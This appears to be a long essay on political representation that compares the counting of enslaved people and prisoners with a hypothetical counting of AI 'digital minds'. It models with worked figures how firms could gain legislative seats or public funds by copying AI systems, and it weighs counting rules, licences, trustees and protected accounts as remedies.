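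Prison jobs seem to be a stronger motive than population counts for holding more people. Suppose a sentencing bill would keep 200 more people in a prison in a state legislative district of 20,000. They would make up 1 percent of the district, and the other residents' votes would gain about 1 percent in weight at the next redistricting, up to ten years later. The extra inmates would also protect guards' jobs in the next budget. A legislator facing re-election has good reason to care about the jobs and hardly any to care about the added voting weight.

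### How legislators treat the prisoners they gain

Legislators from prison districts get extra weight from the prisoners counted there but do little for them. The Brennan Center quotes an Iowa state representative who, when asked whether he considered the prisoners in his district to be residents, answered "not really". It also cites Todd Breitbart's comment to the Census Bureau that legislators do not offer prisoners the services they provide to permanent residents.

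Representatives from the cities did some of this work instead. Joanna McClinton, a state representative from Philadelphia, said her office still helped constituents imprisoned elsewhere. Harold Dutton, a state representative from Houston, had a staff member who handled requests from prisoners from his district. These are statements by a few people, some of whom had an interest in changing the rule, but they agree with the Indiana survey, in which legislators saw prisoners as constituents of their home districts.

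This neglect removes one reason a legislator might have to oppose a prison. A thousand new free residents would bring letters, complaints and votes against an unresponsive member, while a thousand prisoners add just as much to the district's population and make very little work for its legislator. This doesn't show that legislators seek prisoners for that reason.

### The incentive to acquire more people

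The three-fifths clause gave states a reason to acquire enslaved people, but there is little evidence that it changed how many they held. Virginia could have gained seats more easily by freeing its slaves, since those who stayed would have counted in full. Freeing all of them in 1790 would have added three House seats, and the state could still have denied freed people the vote. But owners would have lost their labour, and no state freed its slaves to gain seats. Slaveholders plainly valued that labour, and their control over the people who did it, far more than the seats.

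Counting prisoners gives a state as a whole even less incentive to hold more of them. It does give competing districts an incentive to want prisons, but jobs are a stronger one. The argument that counting prisoners encourages imprisonment somewhat resembles the Trump administration's claim in 2020 that counting unauthorised immigrants rewards states for attracting them. In both cases, a fraction of a future seat is a small reward compared with people's other reasons for acting.

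### The incentive to keep them from voting

The evidence is much stronger that counting people gave states an incentive to keep them from voting than that it gave states an incentive to hold more of them. Southern states took the vote from most Black men but kept the House seats those men were counted toward, because Congress never applied the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty of reduced representation. Their main reason was to control their own governments, and they would probably have done the same if House seats had depended on something else.

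Prisoners are different because the few who can vote do so at their old address. Letting every inmate vote this way would not reduce the weight of a district that contains a prison, so its legislator has no direct electoral reason to oppose it. The legislator could have a reason to oppose letting prisoners vote in the prison's district, because they could change who wins. In Anamosa's Ward 2, where two write-in votes once won a council seat, the inmates could have chosen the member.

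### The incentive to defend the rule

Those who benefit from a count have consistently tried to protect it. At the Convention, Edmund Randolph of Virginia asked for "express security" that the ratio would include slaves, because he had noticed that some delegates meant to leave them out and he did not want to let the legislature decide. William Davie threatened to keep North Carolina out of the Union to protect the count as well. Opponents of counting prisoners at their home addresses have likewise argued that it hurts the communities where the prisoners are held.

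Defending a rule is also much easier than acting on the other two incentives, because it doesn't require buying anyone or passing a law. The three-fifths clause was especially safe because only a constitutional amendment could remove it. An amendment normally needed two-thirds of each house of Congress as well as the approval of the states, and the South would have had enough House members to block one even without the clause's extra seats.

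Prison counts are easier to change than the three-fifths clause was. A state legislature can usually change its redistricting data by an ordinary law. In any large legislature, the members who lose from counting prisoners where they are held outnumber those who gain, although most lose only a little and may not notice. By February 2026 sixteen states had decided to count prisoners at their home addresses when drawing legislative districts, while the three-fifths clause lasted until the Civil War had freed the people it counted.

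## What would happen if digital minds were counted in favour of those who control them?

A digital mind is a computer-based system with interests that matter morally, or one that people treat as having them. Experts dispute whether any exists. No country gives AI systems a vote or counts them when it shares out seats, so the question is hypothetical. But the formula from the first section would apply to software as it does to people, because it uses only the number of counted non-voters and the weight given to each.

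### Personhood laws and expert opinion

At least four American states have barred AI systems from becoming legal persons. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 to 2 in March. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported in September that a Kentucky legislator was introducing another bill.

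Several sponsors worry that people will use machines to avoid responsibility. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. Tennessee's sponsor pointed to attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems as candidates for public office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Ohio's sponsor gave a religious reason, that humans bear God's image.

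These laws would not necessarily stop a state from counting digital minds. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* defines legal personhood as a set of rights and obligations, and being counted gives a person neither. The law also bars land from being a legal person, yet Norway's formula counts land when allocating seats. The words "whole number of persons" would make it hard to add software to the federal count, so a state is more likely to start with its own legislature or grant formulas.

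Experts disagree about whether AI systems have interests or will soon. The Regulatory Review's article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would have any "inner experience" within ten years was 25 to 30 percent. Tony Rost, who wrote the article, thinks no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he objects that the state laws have no expiry date and no provision for new evidence.

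In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher says he and a colleague checked twelve theories of consciousness and concluded that only surprisingly sceptical assumptions would put the chance of conscious, sentient AI by 2030 below one in 1,000. He calls their model a proof of concept. Anyone certain that only living neurons can be conscious would put the chance at zero.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the philosopher John Rawls's account, on which a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything, though they don't think any present system has both. A state that used this test might count quite different systems from one that tested for sentience.

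### Copies and votes

Most writing on digital minds and politics starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could soon outnumber humans, since little besides the supply of hardware would limit their growth. Ordinary democratic principles would then give them control of the government, including taxes and property law.

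Shulman and Bostrom doubt that people would let even other humans gain votes by copying themselves. They expect that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves, countries would change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share one vote with all the copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, to give people less reason to make them.

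*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse single beings that have enormous claims with large numbers of beings that have ordinary ones. Only the number of minds matters for apportionment, because a count gives every mind the same weight however strong its interests are.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has written about this problem since a 2015 blog post, *how robots and monsters might break*, about beings that can divide and merge. In the draft paper *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that individual rights need stable persons we can count. In an excerpt posted as *New in Draft*, he imagines a rich AI person, "Robo-Elon", who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election. A seven-year waiting period would delay the abuse, but there would still be political chaos after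 a few elections. Letting each AI person duplicate only once a year would help little, since the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade.

Schwitzgebel also imagines that Robo-Elon makes the million duplicates the day before the census. This is closer to the historical cases, because the duplicates would not need the right to vote to be counted. A waiting period for voting would not prevent this, since the census counts even newborns.

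### Two states and a hundred seats

Suppose two states, Alder and Birch, have 5 million people each and share 100 seats in proportion to their counted populations, so each has 50. A firm then starts running 16.7 million digital minds in Birch, and the law counts each of them as three-fifths of a person. They add about 10 million to Birch's count, which rises to 15 million out of 20 million, and Birch gets 75 seats.

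Alder has lost no residents, but its delegation has halved. It has one seat for every 200,000 people, while Birch has one for every 67,000, so a vote in Birch counts three times as much.

If D is the number of digital minds in Birch, in millions, and w is the weight of each, then

Birch's seats = 100 × (5 + wD) / (10 + wD).

Only the product wD matters, so Birch can make up for any lower weight by hosting more minds. The table ignores rounding.

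| Birch's seats | Minds needed at full weight | At three-fifths | At one hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 204,000 | 340,000 | 20.4 million |
| 75 | 10 million | 16.7 million | 1 billion |
| 90 | 40 million | 66.7 million | 4 billion |

A low fixed weight therefore only raises the price of a seat. If keeping a copy running over the counting date costs $10, 75 seats cost $167 million when each copy counts as three-fifths of a person and $10 billion when it counts as one hundredth. If the cost per copy falls to ten cents, the 75 seats cost $100 million even at one hundredth. Shulman and Bostrom note that the cost of computing has fallen enormously.

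Sebo asks whether beings that are less likely to matter should get less moral weight. On this approach, a count could give a system with a one-in-1,000 chance of mattering a weight of one thousandth, which would be easier to justify than the three-fifths ratio. But Birch could still get its 75 seats with 10 billion copies, because the weight would apply to each copy and the firm would choose how many to make.

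Alder could respond by hosting 16.7 million digital minds of its own. Each state would then have 50 seats again, and both would be paying for the minds. Neither could stop hosting them on its own without losing 25 seats.

### Public money

Governments also share out money by population. If Alder and Birch split $10 billion a year in proportion to their counts, the 16.7 million minds raise Birch's share from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. The gain is about $150 a year for each mind, so Birch profits if hosting each one costs less than that. If each mind counted as one hundredth of a person, Birch would need a billion minds for the same gain and would profit only if each cost less than $2.50 a year.

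Money is a stronger motive than seats in one respect, because it arrives every year and Birch doesn't have to win votes in the legislature to use it. Such a formula wouldn't require Birch to spend the money on the digital minds. Birch could instead cut its residents' taxes or pay the firm to stay.

Payments to individuals have the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, and conclude that fast-growing populations of digital minds could soon exhaust it. If the two states pay out $100 billion a year, each of their 10 million people gets $10,000. If 16.7 million digital minds also receive equal shares, the payment falls to about $3,700, and with a billion it falls to $99. That might be plenty for a digital mind, but a human could not live on it. Giving the money to whoever benefits most per dollar would be worse for humans, since the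 same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind but only a day for a person.

### A firm that holds the claims as trustee

So far Birch's human voters have gained the seats, and the firm has gained only what it could get from those voters. The law could instead make the firm a trustee, which would hold the digital minds' claims and have a duty to use them for the minds' benefit.

If the claims included votes, each worth three-fifths of a human vote, the firm would cast the equivalent of 10 million human votes in a state with perhaps 3.5 million human voters. If it could spread the minds across Birch's districts as it liked, it could choose all 75 members. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises the same worry about corporations, since a corporation's vote would in practice be an extra vote for the people in charge of it.

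Even the City of London's rule for business voters, which gives large firms fewer votes per worker, would not limit the firm for long. If each digital mind counted as a worker, 16.7 million of them in one office would entitle the firm to about 334,000 voters. Splitting them into separate offices of five would raise that to more than 3.3 million.

A trustee's duty is also hard to enforce when the trustee designed the beneficiary. Parents can't choose what their child needs, but the firm could build minds that want low taxes on data centres, then vote for low taxes and truthfully say it was carrying out their wishes. If it also held their basic income, it could spend the money on hosting fees paid to itself.

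### How digital minds differ from the people counted before

Controllers could add digital minds to the count faster than they have ever been able to add people. Slave traders took decades to bring in enough people to add a few House seats, and a prison takes years to build, but copying software takes almost no time if there is hardware to run it on. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to erase digital minds often and replace them with newer ones. A firm could delete all 16.7 million the day after the count, and Birch would keep its extra seats until the next count.

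There is also no agreed unit for counting digital minds. Suppose the firm runs one AI model on 50,000 computers. Each computer handles 200 conversations at a time, and each conversation lasts half an hour before another replaces it. The table shows four ways to count them, giving each mind full weight.

| What counts as one digital mind | Number | Birch's seats |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 50 |
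| Each computer running it | 50,000 | 50 |
| Each conversation under way at a given moment | 10 million | 75 |
| Each conversation in the course of a day | 480 million | 99 |

Philosophers and lawyers have not agreed on which unit to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting one agent for each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that these bundles are hard to find in practice, because systems from different companies can work together smoothly and labs can easily copy them. On this test, the 10 million conversations might be a single agent if they all pursue the same goals.

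*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers measuring the amount of cognitive work done instead, which avoids having to decide what counts as one mind. But a firm could increase that figure by running pointless calculations. The expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) specified no unit, partly because its authors couldn't find a good one and partly because they thought the choice would barely affect most answers. In apportionment, though, the number of seats would depend almost entirely on the unit.

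Differences in speed make it even harder to decide what counts as one person. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person who saves money by running duplicates at a hundredth of normal speed, and asks whether each should get a hundredth of a vote. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply to Bostrom and Shulman, argues that their list adapts human rights to beings for which the framework may not work. This objection is persuasive at least for counting, which assumes agreement on where one person ends and the next begins.

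The location of digital minds is just as uncertain, because usual residence means little for a model that can run in Alder and Birch at the same time. The firm could also move all its minds from Birch to Alder in seconds, which would give Alder 75 seats and Birch 25. Because Birch would lose 50 seats if the firm left, a credible threat to leave would be enough for the firm to ask for tax cuts in return for staying. No single slaveholder had this power, because nobody owned enough people to change a state's delegation by moving them.

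Finally, the controller can set what digital minds want. Slaveholders tried to make people obedient and mostly had to use force. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a firm could instead copy one unusually compliant mind to create an enormous exploited underclass that consented to everything. If asked, those minds might say that Birch represented them well.

### Objections to the comparison with slavery

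Enslaved people were persons, whatever their owners claimed, and it is doubtful that any AI system is one. Comparing enslaved people to AI systems can therefore wrongly suggest that the humanity of enslaved people was once an open question. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall how often philosophers denied that some groups of people could reason, but they say they don't mean to draw an easy analogy, because the case for AI personhood is far less obvious than the case for human equality.

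This is a good reason to be careful about what the comparison covers. We can compare the counting rules without deciding what AI systems are, because Birch gets its 75 seats whether or not its digital minds feel anything. If they feel nothing, they are more like the northern cattle and horses that Elbridge Gerry mentioned at the Constitutional Convention, and there is even less reason to count them.

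Some people may object that slavery was wrong because owners forced people to work who wanted to be free, while a digital mind might be glad to work. Bostrom and Shulman partly agree, since they don't think designing an AI system's motives is generally wrong. But they think consent is a poor safeguard when someone has engineered it, and that nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to have been made.

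Digital minds may also have very different needs from humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over them would resemble racial supremacy. They answer that unequal treatment need not be unfair if a digital mind differs greatly from a human one. This argument does not apply to a close copy of a human brain. They also warn against using our treatment of animals as a model.

When an interviewer asked Sebo whether we might walk into "AI slavery" by accident, he mainly compared AI systems to animals. People bred animals to be useful, scaled up that use with industrial methods and became economically dependent on it. He thinks we will probably treat AI systems the same way unless we change our minds about them. Animals are a better comparison than slavery for how digital minds would be made, because people would create them for a purpose, but a worse one for apportionment, because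 states gain no seats for their animals.

A more practical worry is that companies will use sympathy for AI systems to escape regulation or liability, as some critics quoted by The Regulatory Review suspect they already do. The history of slavery should make people more alert to this, since in 1787 slaveholders wanted enslaved people counted in full.

### The cost of counting none

A rule that gives digital minds no weight keeps Alder and Birch at 50 seats each, however many copies the firm makes. But if some of those minds have interests, nobody represents those interests. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI system called Emma, whose mind is much like an ordinary adult's. She must follow laws and company rules she had no part in making. The company won't let her develop political opinions, because they might annoy its users.

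Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma*, expects that we may soon build systems whose personhood is debatable. We may then sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice if we treat them as persons, or do them grave wrongs if we don't.

Adding Emma to Birch's count would give Birch's voters more power over her while leaving her without a vote, so it would not solve this dilemma. Leaving her out would at least deny them that extra power, but a legislator could still ignore her without losing anything.

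## Which counting rules would stop digital minds from enriching their controllers?

Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research questions about the rights of digital minds, asks how a democracy could include them without letting whoever manufactures the most of them dominate the electorate. Nobody has a settled answer, but several writers have suggested partial ones, and the history of counting enslaved people, disenfranchised citizens and prisoners suggests others.

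We can test counting rules on Alder and Birch, the two states from the last section. Each starts with 5 million people and 50 of the 100 seats. Counting a firm's 16.7 million digital minds in Birch at three-fifths each raises Birch to 75 seats. A rule that works should bring Birch back to about 50. It also matters whether the firm can raise Birch's count by making more minds, whether the people who enforce the rule would gain by breaking it, whether anyone can check the figures, and whether the minds benefit from the rule.

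### Counting none, or counting at a discount

If digital minds are not counted, Birch has 50 seats no matter how many the firm runs, and nobody has to decide what counts as one mind. The nearest precedent is the no-fifths rule that the Convention rejected in 1787. Birch's officials could still invent human residents, but the census already has to guard against that kind of fraud.

The weak point is the effect on the minds themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary AI system, Emma, and calls her position "wrongful disenfranchisement" because she has as much interest as a human adult in shaping the rules she lives under. She also cannot own property or choose to sign a contract. Forethought asks whether minds could consent to being created without certain political rights. But a firm could build minds that agree to this, so their agreement would prove little.

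Counting each digital mind as a fraction of a person, to reflect uncertainty about whether it is one, doesn't help much. Schwitzgebel considers a society that thinks its AI systems are 15 percent likely to be persons and gives each one 15 percent of a vote. He rejects this because it would make the systems second-class citizens if they are persons, and their votes could still swing elections if they are not. If the census also counted each mind as 15 percent of a person, Birch would get 60 seats, but the firm could bring it back to 75 by running 66.7 million minds.

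### Counting only minds that vote freely

The law could count a mind only if it can vote and the firm does not direct its vote. This resembles Thaddeus Stevens's 1865 proposal to apportion seats by the number of legal voters. It also fits part of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument, that any AI system that qualified as a person would be entitled to full political enfranchisement.

Birch's seats would then depend on how many minds passed the test. It would have 50 seats if none passed, 57 if one in ten passed and each counted in full, and 81 if all passed. In that last case, digital voters would outnumber its 3.5 million human voters by almost five to one.

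The firm could control votes without directing anyone, by building minds that want what it wants. A secret ballot protects voters from an employer's threats, but not from an employer who chose their preferences. Testing for installed preferences would be hard and perhaps offensive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that making a prospective citizen prove her inner capacities would insult her, and that an agent who acts as competently as we do should be presumed equal. But a preference the firm installed looks like any other from outside. Birch's own election officials would probably run the test, and every mind they passed would count toward Birch's seats.

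### Cutting the host's seats

The Reduction Clause suggests a harsher rule, under which a state that hosts digital minds and denies them the vote loses representation in proportion. With every mind counted in full, Birch has 21.7 million inhabitants and 20.2 million adults, of whom only the 3.5 million humans can vote. The clause's formula gives

21.7 million × (3.5 / 20.2) = about 3.8 million.

Birch gets 43 seats, fewer than if it hosted no minds. The penalty is too large because digital minds have no children, so they raise the number of adults without a vote faster than they raise the population.

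This would give Birch a strong reason to turn the firm away, but the penalty falls on Birch's voters, and the firm loses nothing directly. Alder, which gains seven seats, might even pay the firm to stay in Birch. Birch could escape the penalty by giving the minds the vote, which would take it from 43 seats to 81.

Congress would have to enforce the rule, and it never enforced the original. The figures would also be hard to get, because a state that loses seats for each mind would have reason not to count them, and owners would prefer to hide the software from the census.

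### Crediting the minds to another place

Reallocation credits prisoners to their home addresses, but a digital mind has no earlier address, so the law would have to choose one.

If the law spread the 16.7 million minds between the states in proportion to their human populations, each state would gain the same number and Birch would have 50 seats, just as if none were counted. If it credited them all to Alder, Alder would have 75 seats and Birch 25, and Alder's politicians would want Birch to host more. The law could also count each mind where its customers live. The firm couldn't easily move its customers, though it could open accounts for people who never use them.

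Unlike a prisoner, a digital mind has no family among the voters at home, so it gains nothing from any of these versions.

### One vote shared among copies

Under the vote-sharing rule that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for human duplicates, a woman who made 99 copies of herself would have a hundredth of a vote, as would each copy. A firm has no vote to share, so its digital minds would get no votes unless the law treated the first mind in each line of copies as the creator.

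Suppose the law counts all copies of one original as one person, and the firm copied its 16.7 million minds from 1,000 originals. Those minds would add 1,000 people to Birch's count, and Birch would still have 50 seats. The firm would need about 204,000 separate originals to win Birch another seat.

Schwitzgebel describes a being that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. On Thursday it splits again, and 200 of the copies go on to live separate lives. If each copy had a full vote, the being could split just before an election to gain votes. If the copies share one vote and the other 800 merge back into one, each of the 201 remaining individuals has 1/201 of a vote for the rest of its life. The 200 would be badly underrepresented unless they merged again, and Schwitzgebel thinks being forced to merge might be like a death sentence.

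The firm could also alter each copy slightly and claim to have made 16.7 million originals. Officials would then have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately, and nobody has a test for that. The rule is more promising for human duplicates, or for digital minds that grow apart over many years, than for newly made digital minds.

### A fixed share for all digital minds

Lawmakers could instead reserve a fixed number of seats for digital minds, say 10 of the 100, no matter how many digital minds exist. The other 90 would follow human population, giving Alder and Birch 45 each. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar but narrower design goal for decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that run shared software and funds by online voting. The goal is to cap AI agents' voting power at a set fraction of the total.

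The firm can't increase the ten seats, but someone has to elect the members who fill them. If Birch's human voters elect them because the minds run there, Birch has 55 seats. If the minds elect them, firms will compete for the seats by running more minds. Suppose two firms run 16.7 million minds each and can count on five seats each. If one doubles its minds, it has two-thirds of the votes and nearly seven seats, until the other firm does the same. *Toward Web 4.0* raises a similar concern, that a few operators of AI models could decide outcomes in place of the wider community.

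Ten seats could also matter more than their number suggests. Whenever Alder and Birch disagreed, 45 to 45, the ten would decide.

### Is a fixed share unjust?

If the minds are persons, the rule is unfair to them. With 16.7 million minds, each seat represents 1.67 million minds or about 111,000 humans, so a human counts 15 times as much as a mind. With a billion minds, a human would count 900 times as much.

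Shulman and Bostrom endorse two principles that seem hard to reconcile with a ceiling that applies only to digital minds. If two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status regardless of what they are made of, and regardless of how they came into existence. The objection holds even if no digital mind has extraordinary needs, because a billion ordinary ones would each lose most of a vote. White politicians in Mississippi after the Civil War were also right that equal votes could give a majority control of the government, but that did not justify what they did.

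Shulman and Bostrom reply that we should ask whether we would accept the same limit on humans. If people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, governments would surely restrict births, so a limit on copying needn't be prejudice against machines. This is a good argument for making copies share votes. It is weaker support for giving digital minds a fixed share of the vote, because that also reduces the vote of a mind that never copied itself.

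"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" defends compromise, arguing that giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans might be nearly as good for each side as its favourite outcome, because advanced AI would create so much wealth. Humans could live very well on that share of the wealth, but with the same share of seats they would lose every vote, including the vote on whether to keep their wealth. Digital minds with ten seats would be almost as exposed whenever humans agreed among themselves, so they would need basic rights that the majority couldn't repeal.

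The better reply is that as long as a firm decides how many minds exist and what they want, equal votes would give power to the firm. Denying the minds those votes would take away little that they could have used for themselves. In Mississippi, by contrast, nobody could create Black voters overnight or choose how they would vote. This reply justifies a fixed share only while the firm has that control. A law that adopted one should say what would end it, because the humans who benefited would be slow to end it themselves.

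### Licences and an earlier counting date

Bostrom and Shulman see regulating the creation of minds as the alternative to changing "one person, one vote." In their earlier paper, they suggest regulating reproduction through a quota of permits or a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs.

If a federal agency let each state host a million minds, and each counted as three-fifths of a person, Alder and Birch would have 50 seats each. If only Birch used its quota, it would have 53. Requiring the firm to post a bond for a decade's hosting would do more for the minds. If that hosting cost $1,000 per mind, the firm would have to put up $16.7 billion, and it couldn't save money by deleting the minds the day after the census. A state agency would be the wrong body to issue permits, since Birch would at first gain a seat for roughly every 340,000 it issued.

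The strictest licence would be the ban that Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose on creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. Developers could build only machines that are plainly not persons or machines that everyone recognises as persons. Schwitzgebel admits that the ban could block valuable work and would need more coordination among companies and governments than is likely.

Lawmakers could also count digital minds as they stood on an earlier date. If that date came before the firm arrived, Birch would have 50 seats. Lawmakers should choose a date that has already passed when they announce it, or firms would rush to add digital minds before it. Freezing the whole count would deny growing places their fair share of seats, as outdated state maps did until the 1960s, but a law could freeze only the digital count and keep updating the human one.

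Checking licences would mean looking inside private computers, which Bostrom and Shulman think a society with digital minds must be able to do. They imagine an inspector, itself a digital mind, that would have full access, report whether it found a crime and then discard its memories of the visit. Anyone could read its source code. They add that encryption may make some things easier to hide. Hiding matters less for apportionment, because a hidden mind brings no seats. The inspector would mostly have to confirm that the minds being counted were real and licensed.

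### A tax on the same count

The Constitution's link between seats and direct taxes suggests taxing states by the same count that determines their seats. Suppose Alder and Birch split both a $10 billion federal tax and $10 billion in grants by counted population. If the digital minds are counted, Birch pays $7.5 billion in tax and receives $7.5 billion in grants. The tax cancels Birch's financial gain, but Birch still has 75 seats.

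The state that pays the larger share of the tax would also have a majority in the legislature that sets the rate, so it could repeal the tax. To prevent this, the tax would have to be automatic and protected from change by an ordinary vote.

Birch gains about $150 a year in grants for each mind, so it could refund any smaller duty on the firm and still profit. Even a higher duty would still let the firm buy extra seats. Linking seats to taxes would help keep the count accurate, as Madison hoped it would for the census, because a firm would have reason to overstate its number of minds to win seats and to understate it to save tax. These incentives would balance only if the seats and the tax were worth about the same to the firm.

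### Accounts the controller cannot touch

If the worry is money, the law could require each mind's share to be paid into an account in that mind's name. The $10 billion in grants comes to $500 for each counted person. Alder's residents would get $2.5 billion, Birch's the same, and the minds' accounts $5 billion. Birch would no longer profit from hosting the minds, but residents of both states would receive half of what they did before the firm arrived.

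Forethought suggests that AI companies promise to pay their systems and set aside money or shares to do so. Once scientists could tell what a model had wanted, the company would reconstruct the model and put the money towards its goals. Forethought expects the promise to cost little for companies whose systems share their aims, because those systems would return the payment or spend it in ways the company approved.

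The firm could still profit, because its minds might choose to give the $5 billion back. The law could forbid such gifts, but the minds would still need someone to host them, and the firm could charge them everything they had. To prevent that, they would need the right to move to another host.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for several rights of this kind. Digital people could own property, make contracts and sue humans who harmed them. They might also have a right to leave certain conditions permanently, because someone could otherwise revive them from a saved copy. The paper warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. A legislature could limit that risk by starting with the rights to leave and to sue, which don't become much more dangerous as the number of digital people grows.

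Accounts don't change the number of seats. If payments came from a population formula, they would also give the firm a reason to make more minds whenever it could get the money back. If the firm had to fund the accounts itself, each extra mind would cost it more.

### A trustee the controller does not choose

Bostrom and Shulman propose that the largest AI organisations appoint an "algorithmic welfare officer", whose duties would include representing the interests of digital minds. This would be a start, but the company would hire the officer, could dismiss them, and could create more of the digital minds they represent. The officer would also fail the enforceable duty test, one of the five tests for a proxy. A court-appointed guardian or a child welfare agency is a better model.

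The trustee should not cast the minds' votes, or one official could outvote all of Birch's humans. Its budget should not depend on the number of minds either, or it would have a reason to welcome more of them. A trustee with a flat budget and the rights to inspect and sue would not change the allocation of seats.

A trustee would also have to find out what the minds wanted. *Futures with Digital Minds* points out that companies may train their systems not to claim experiences or rights, to avoid regulators and controversy. Forethought lists some ways around this. Researchers could make a system a credible offer and see what it asks for. They could also tell it to think about baseball for yes and soccer for no, then read the answer from its internal activity, which the company's training is less likely to have shaped directly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of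 a mind veto later changes to it. A trustee that kept such copies could tell whether a firm had changed what its minds wanted, although a mind built to be compliant from the start would have no earlier version that would object.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Birch's seats | Can the firm raise the number? | Who enforces it, and are they tempted to break it? | Can anyone check the figures? | Do the minds benefit? |
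|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | 50 | No | Census officials, little | Nothing to check | No |
| Count only free voters | 50 to 81 | Yes, by building loyal minds | State officials, strongly | Hardly | Those that vote |
| Cut seats for minds denied a vote | 43 | No, more minds cost seats | Congress, which never applied the original | Poorly, since hosts hide them | Only if they get the vote |
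| Credit minds elsewhere | 50, or 25 if all go to Alder | Not for Birch | Census officials, little | Depends on the address chosen | No |
| Share one vote among copies | 50 | Only with new originals | Census officials, little | Poorly | A little |
| Fixed ten seats | 45 to 55 | Not the total, but its own part | Legislature, which may keep the share too low | Yes, for the total | If they or a trustee fill the seats |
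| Licences or an earlier date | 50 to 53 | Up to the quota | Federal agency, less than a state | With inspections | If there is a bond |
| Tax on the same count | 75 | Yes, at a price | Congress, where Birch has a majority | Better than most | No |
| Protected accounts | No effect | Yes, if a formula pays | Courts, little | Payments, yes | If they can leave |
| Independent trustee | No effect | No | Trustee and courts, little | In part | Yes |

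Some of these are published proposals. Shulman and Bostrom raise vote-sharing, permits and bonds, Forethought defends payments, and the welfare officer is a weaker form of the trustee. The cap on AI voting power comes from the rules of online organisations and is extended here to a national legislature. Supporters of the state laws against AI personhood would probably favour counting none, though mostly for other reasons. Several others are inferences from the historical cases: the penalty, the transfer to another place, the tax link, the earlier date, the test for free votes and a trustee whom the firm does not appoint.

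No single rule both reliably keeps Birch at 50 seats and does much for the minds, so a sensible law would combine several. It could leave digital minds out of the apportionment count, make each firm pay into accounts for the minds it runs, and give an independent trustee the power to enforce their rights. Birch would keep 50 seats, and a firm that made more minds would pay more. Emma would have money and someone to sue on her behalf, but she would still have no say over the laws she lived under. Her case for a vote would be much stronger if licences limited copying and she could leave the firm.

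Lawmakers would have to pass such a law before the first census that counted the minds. If they waited, Birch's 75 members would have to vote to give up 25 of their own seats.
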